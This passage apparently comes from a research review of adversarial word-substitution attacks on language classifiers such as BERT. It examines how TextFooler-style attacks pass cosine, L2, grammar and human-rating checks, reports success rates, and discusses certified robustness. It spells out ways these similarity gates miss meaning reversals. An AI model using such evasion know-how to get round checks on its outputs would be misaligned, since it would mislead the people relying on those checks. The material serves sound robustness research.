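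TextFooler's sentence-similarity check is also weaker than its threshold suggests, because the published pseudocode compares each candidate with the current version of the sentence, which may already contain earlier replacements. Two steps of 0.5 radians in the same direction would each pass, but the cosine with the original would then be only 0.54. TextAttack's version computes the sentence vectors from a 15-word window around the edit, so the rest of a long text doesn't dilute the edit's effect, but it skips the check for texts shorter than the window. Film-review sentences average 20 words, so many of the shorter ones get no sentence-level check.

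When the sentence score does apply, it may tell us little beyond how many words changed. Jin and colleagues compared average similarity with the average share of words changed, across their datasets and target models. A straight line accounted for 94% of the variation in the classification tasks and 97% in the entailment tasks. The formula for joined vectors predicts this kind of relation, though individual sentences may vary more than the averages do.

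### Setting thresholds from human ratings

Early human evaluations seemed to support these thresholds. Alzantot and colleagues' volunteers rated the similarity of original and altered texts at 2.23 on average, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Jin and colleagues' judges gave TextFooler's changes similarity scores of 0.91 out of 1 on film reviews and 0.86 on entailment sentences. Morris and colleagues objected to the wording of such surveys, because people may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words.

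Morris and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Workers saw the two passages side by side, with the differences highlighted. For each attack method and dataset, the researchers randomly chose 100 successful adversarial examples and collected ten ratings of each. They considered the meaning preserved if the average rating was at least 4. The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the attack by Alzantot and colleagues. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common rating.

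Morris and colleagues then used surveys to choose stricter thresholds. Workers rated whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and the researchers used these ratings to set a minimum word cosine of 0.9. Keeping that minimum, they generated examples at sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. Workers agreed, on average, that the examples preserved the original meaning at 0.98.

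LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 38% of the perturbations from the two attacks. The adjusted version of TextFooler therefore added a separate grammar check, which rejected any substitution that introduced an error LanguageTool could detect. The table shows the effect of all three changes on attacks against BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
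|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% |
| SNLI entailment | Not rated | 94.5%, 7.2% |
| MNLI entailment | Not rated | 95.1%, 14.8% |

Attack success fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset, so most of the earlier successes depended on substitutions that the stricter checks reject. The word-similarity threshold had the largest effect. Removing it raised attack success on film-review sentences from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence-similarity threshold raised it to 28.7% and removing the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%. Strict checks can also reject harmless substitutions, so a low success rate does not prove that the model is robust.

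The 0.98 threshold is specific to the setup in which Morris and colleagues tuned it. They used a BERT-based sentence encoder, whereas TextFooler used the Universal Sentence Encoder, and the same cosine can indicate different degrees of similarity in different encoders. They also chose the threshold from ratings of how well substitutions preserved meaning, and those substitutions had already passed the word-level check.

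### What passes a cosine gate

A similarity threshold works only if valid substitutions score higher than invalid ones. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested this on news articles that TextFooler had altered. They counted a replacement as valid if it was a synonym of the original word in the sense used in the sentence. For example, "commend" is valid in "I highly recommend it", but "urge" is not, because it matches a different sense of "recommend".

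One study measured how well a word-cosine threshold separated valid synonyms from each type of invalid replacement. It used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Invalid replacement | Separation from valid synonyms |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.980 |
| Random common word | 0.900 |
| Synonym in a different sense | 0.627 |
| Another form of the same word | 0.433 |

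The cosine threshold rejects antonyms well because counter-fitting pushes their vectors apart. It fails worst on other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". These usually break the grammar, but they tend to be closer to the original than real synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore tends to remove synonyms first, which can make the remaining substitutes less grammatical overall.

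Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings does not reliably detect changes in meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each article and compared the original with the altered version using the Universal Sentence Encoder. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and other forms of the same word scored highest. Even replacing words with random common ones kept the cosine at roughly 0.80 or more, while many attacks use thresholds of 0.85 or lower.

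The grammar checker missed many of the same errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool found no mistakes and changed the verb forms by a rule that always makes the sentence ungrammatical. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence, but LanguageTool detected an average of only 0.97 errors per sentence. The adjusted TextFooler's output is therefore free only of the errors that LanguageTool can detect.

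Taking candidates from WordNet does not guarantee real synonyms either. In an attack that did so, 20.2% of 26,600 replacements matched the original word's sense in the sentence, while 75.4% matched another of its senses. These shares are approximate because a program identified the senses. The same problem probably explains why "oeuvre" replaced "work" in La Malfa and colleagues' variants.

### Scores and human judgements in 2025 and 2026

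Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, asked people to rate how close TextFooler's versions were to the original texts, from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The average rating was 2.94 for 603 pairs of film reviews and 2.82 for 1,800 pairs of customer reviews. Only 17% of the film reviews and 10% of the customer reviews scored 1, although all the altered texts had passed TextFooler's checks.

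Changing a name made customer reviews seem less close, as when "cables from the us and china" became "yarn from the us and porcelain". Pairs with a changed name averaged 3.12, a statistically significant effect. Pairs with the wrong word form, such as "technician" for "technical", averaged 2.84, almost the same as the average for all pairs. Rating closeness is therefore a poor substitute for asking about grammar directly.

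Tonni and colleagues then added rules against changed names, mismatched word forms and foreign words. They applied the rules to the 449 customer reviews with the worst ratings, and 247 of the new versions scored better. This result probably overstates the benefit, because most of the original ratings came from a single person and raters often disagreed. Some of the worst-rated texts would have scored better on a second rating even without any change.

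Their study compared the ratings with a readability formula but not with cosine similarity. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), by contrast, cites a BERTScore above 0.98 as evidence that TextFooler's edits to scientific papers are "semantically faithful". The two studies used different texts, so they do not directly conflict. However, a raw BERTScore is hard to interpret. In the *Breaking the Reviewer* test, an attack that rewrote the style of the whole text still scored 0.856, and in *RECOM*, answers to the wrong question scored only slightly lower.

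Tacheny compared cosine similarity with human ratings on ordinary sentence pairs, counting a pair as truly similar if people rated it at least 0.8 out of 1. Among pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8, between 29.0% and 73.4% were truly similar, depending on the encoder. Converting each encoder's cosines to the human scale raised this share to between 79% and 86%. The pairs did not include edits that an attacker selected, which are harder to judge because they keep most of the original words.

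*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested separately how well cosine similarity detects shared wording and shared meaning. Each test instruction had variants that kept or reversed its decision, with either high or low word overlap. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, cosines from nine encoder set-ups scored at least 0.975 at distinguishing high from low word overlap, but only 0.440 to 0.815 at distinguishing kept from reversed decisions. The best encoders scored higher, at 0.79 to 0.90, on a narrower comparison between reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap. These values are imprecise because each task had only ten pairs of each kind.

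One reversal Frias tested changes "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", and the two sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Both verbs are in the same position, so the dependency tree could stay the same. The edit may change the grammar little and still change the meaning dangerously, so a claim that an edit is small has to specify whether it refers to grammar or meaning. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists edits that can change both, such as swapping subject and object or attaching a modifier to a different word.

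Language models can now judge meaning in place of people. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge 313 pairs of original and altered texts. The model's judgments had a rank correlation of 0.57 with cosine similarity and −0.37 with edit distance. Tran infers that cosine similarity would duplicate the judge, but 0.57 is only moderate agreement, and the judge can also make mistakes.

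Tran also lists cases where a doubled space or a typo turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one, although the judge rated the meaning as unchanged. Average accuracy can hide such effects. Swapping easily confused words changed about fifty answers in each model Tran tested but barely affected accuracy, because it corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

None of these studies compared cosine similarity or L2 distance with human judgements of grammar.

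### Guarantees within an L2 ball

L2 distance also has a use that does not depend on finding particular substitutions. An L2 ball of radius ε around an embedding x is the set of all vectors within that distance:

B(x, ε) = {z : ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε}

Researchers can train a model to keep its answer constant in the ball by repeatedly finding the point where it does worst and correcting it there. This often helps, but it doesn't prove that the answer is the same at every point in the ball. Such a proof is called a certificate.

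The simplest certificate uses the model's margin, the gap between its scores for the chosen answer and the runner-up. If the margin is m and can change by at most K per unit of distance, no move shorter than m/K can change the answer. With a margin of 2 and K = 4, the certified radius is 0.5. For the linear classifier described earlier, K is the length of the weight vector, so m/K is exactly the distance to the boundary. In a deep network, K is hard to calculate, and a safe overestimate gives a smaller radius than the true one.

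A certificate rules out every successful substitution within the ball, including those nobody has tried. This makes it stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack, which shows only that one search found nothing.

The difficulty is that the ball matches real edits badly. Take a 20-word sentence with context-free word vectors of length one, joined end to end, and a ball of radius 0.5:

| Change | L2 distance | Inside the ball? |
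|---|---|---|
| One word replaced, word cosine 0.9 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Two words replaced, word cosine 0.9 each | 0.63 | No |
| All 20 vectors moved by 0.11 each | 0.49 | Yes |

The certificate covers replacing one word with a close synonym, but not replacing two. It also covers moving all 20 vectors slightly, which rarely produces a real text because few words have a neighbour at a distance of 0.11. Only finitely many 20-word texts exist, so nearly every point in the ball corresponds to no text. Alzantot and colleagues raised a related objection in 2018, that replacing every word with a near neighbour produces odd sentences without a syntax check.

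Sometimes a model's output should change within the certified ball. If "compares" lies within the ball around "compare", a model with a certified acceptability judgement must give both versions of the Shakespeare line the same answer, so it gets one wrong. A certificate for contextual embeddings in the middle of a model covers only the later layers. Replacing one word may also move many of these vectors at once, which takes the sentence out of the ball sooner.

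Another approach is to guarantee a model's answer for every text in a defined set. Morris and colleagues mention work by Huang and others (2019) that does this for all variants within a set edit distance. If the set is small, a researcher can get the guarantee by testing every member, without using an embedding distance. But the number of variants soon becomes too large to test as more replacements are allowed. With 50 candidates for each of 20 words, there are 1,000 variants with one replacement and 475,000 with exactly two.

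### Other checks applied to one pair

Other checks can catch errors that a similarity threshold misses. Jin and colleagues give an example in which a faulty TextFooler substitution changes "A man with headphones is biking" to "A man with headphones is motorcycle". The results below for the tree, the grammar checker and the language model are what one would expect from how these checks work.

| Check | Result for this pair | What it can miss |
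|---|---|---|
| Number of changed words | 1 of 6 | Which word changed, and how |
| Word class filter | Passed | Words that can belong to several classes |
| Parse-tree edit distance, without labels | 0 | Changes in word class or type of link |
| Grammar checker | Should flag the missing article | Errors that no rule covers |
| Language-model probability | Should fall sharply | Fluent sentences with a new structure |
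| Human rating | Depends on the question | Anything the question does not ask about |

The word count is the least informative check. The substitution changes one word in six (17%), which is within both of Alzantot and colleagues' limits, but that word is the root of the sentence. The substitution passed the word class filter because "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb.

The tree comparison would also miss the change, because UUAS ignores labels and only the labels differ. In the Universal Dependencies format, "biking" is the root of the original, with links to "man" and "is". The format also treats a noun after "is" as the root, so "motorcycle" has the same links. The substitution changes "is" from an auxiliary to a linking verb and the last word from a verb to a noun. A comparison that includes labels and word classes would show that the substitution did not preserve the syntax.

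The probability a language model assigns to a sentence can reveal errors for which a grammar checker has no rule, but it also falls when a correct word is rare or surprising. "Can't anyone service you?" would probably score lower than the original even though its structure is intact. Comparison with a control that has similar vocabulary helps separate the two effects. If "is motorcycling" is much more probable than "is motorcycle", the problem is the grammar and not the unusual topic. Alzantot and colleagues' attack ranks candidates without such a control and keeps the best four even if all are ungrammatical.

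People can judge all of these properties if a survey has a separate question for each. For this pair, the questions could be whether the second sentence is grammatical, whether "man" is still the subject, and whether the meaning is the same. If raters were asked only how similar the sentences are, they might give a high rating because five of the six words match. Human judgement is expensive, so it makes sense to discard clear failures with the automatic checks first, then have several people rate a random sample of the variants that pass.

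### What to report

Readers can interpret a similarity score only if they know how the researchers calculated it. The table shows a full report for a hypothetical perturbation.

| Item | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | BERT-base, layer 9 | Typical distances differ between models and layers |
| Pooling | Average of the word vectors | Averaging shrinks the effect of an edit |
| Vector scaling | None; lengths 15.0 and 14.5 | If both lengths were one, each measure would determine the other |
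| Sentence length | 12 words, 1 replaced | The same edit scores differently in a longer sentence |
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | Measures the change in direction |
| L2 distance | 3.6, or 24% of the original's length | Also reflects the change in length |
| Random-pair baseline | Cosine 0.60 and L2 distance 13, for sentences of the same length | Shows how far apart unrelated sentences are |
| Syntax check | Two annotators gave both versions the same labelled tree | Neither distance tests the grammar |

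The report should give each measure's formula as well as its name, since "similarity" may mean a cosine or an angle, and "distance" may mean L2 distance or its square.

For an edit of one or two words, the report should also give the scores for random words in the same positions, which is the stricter baseline described earlier.
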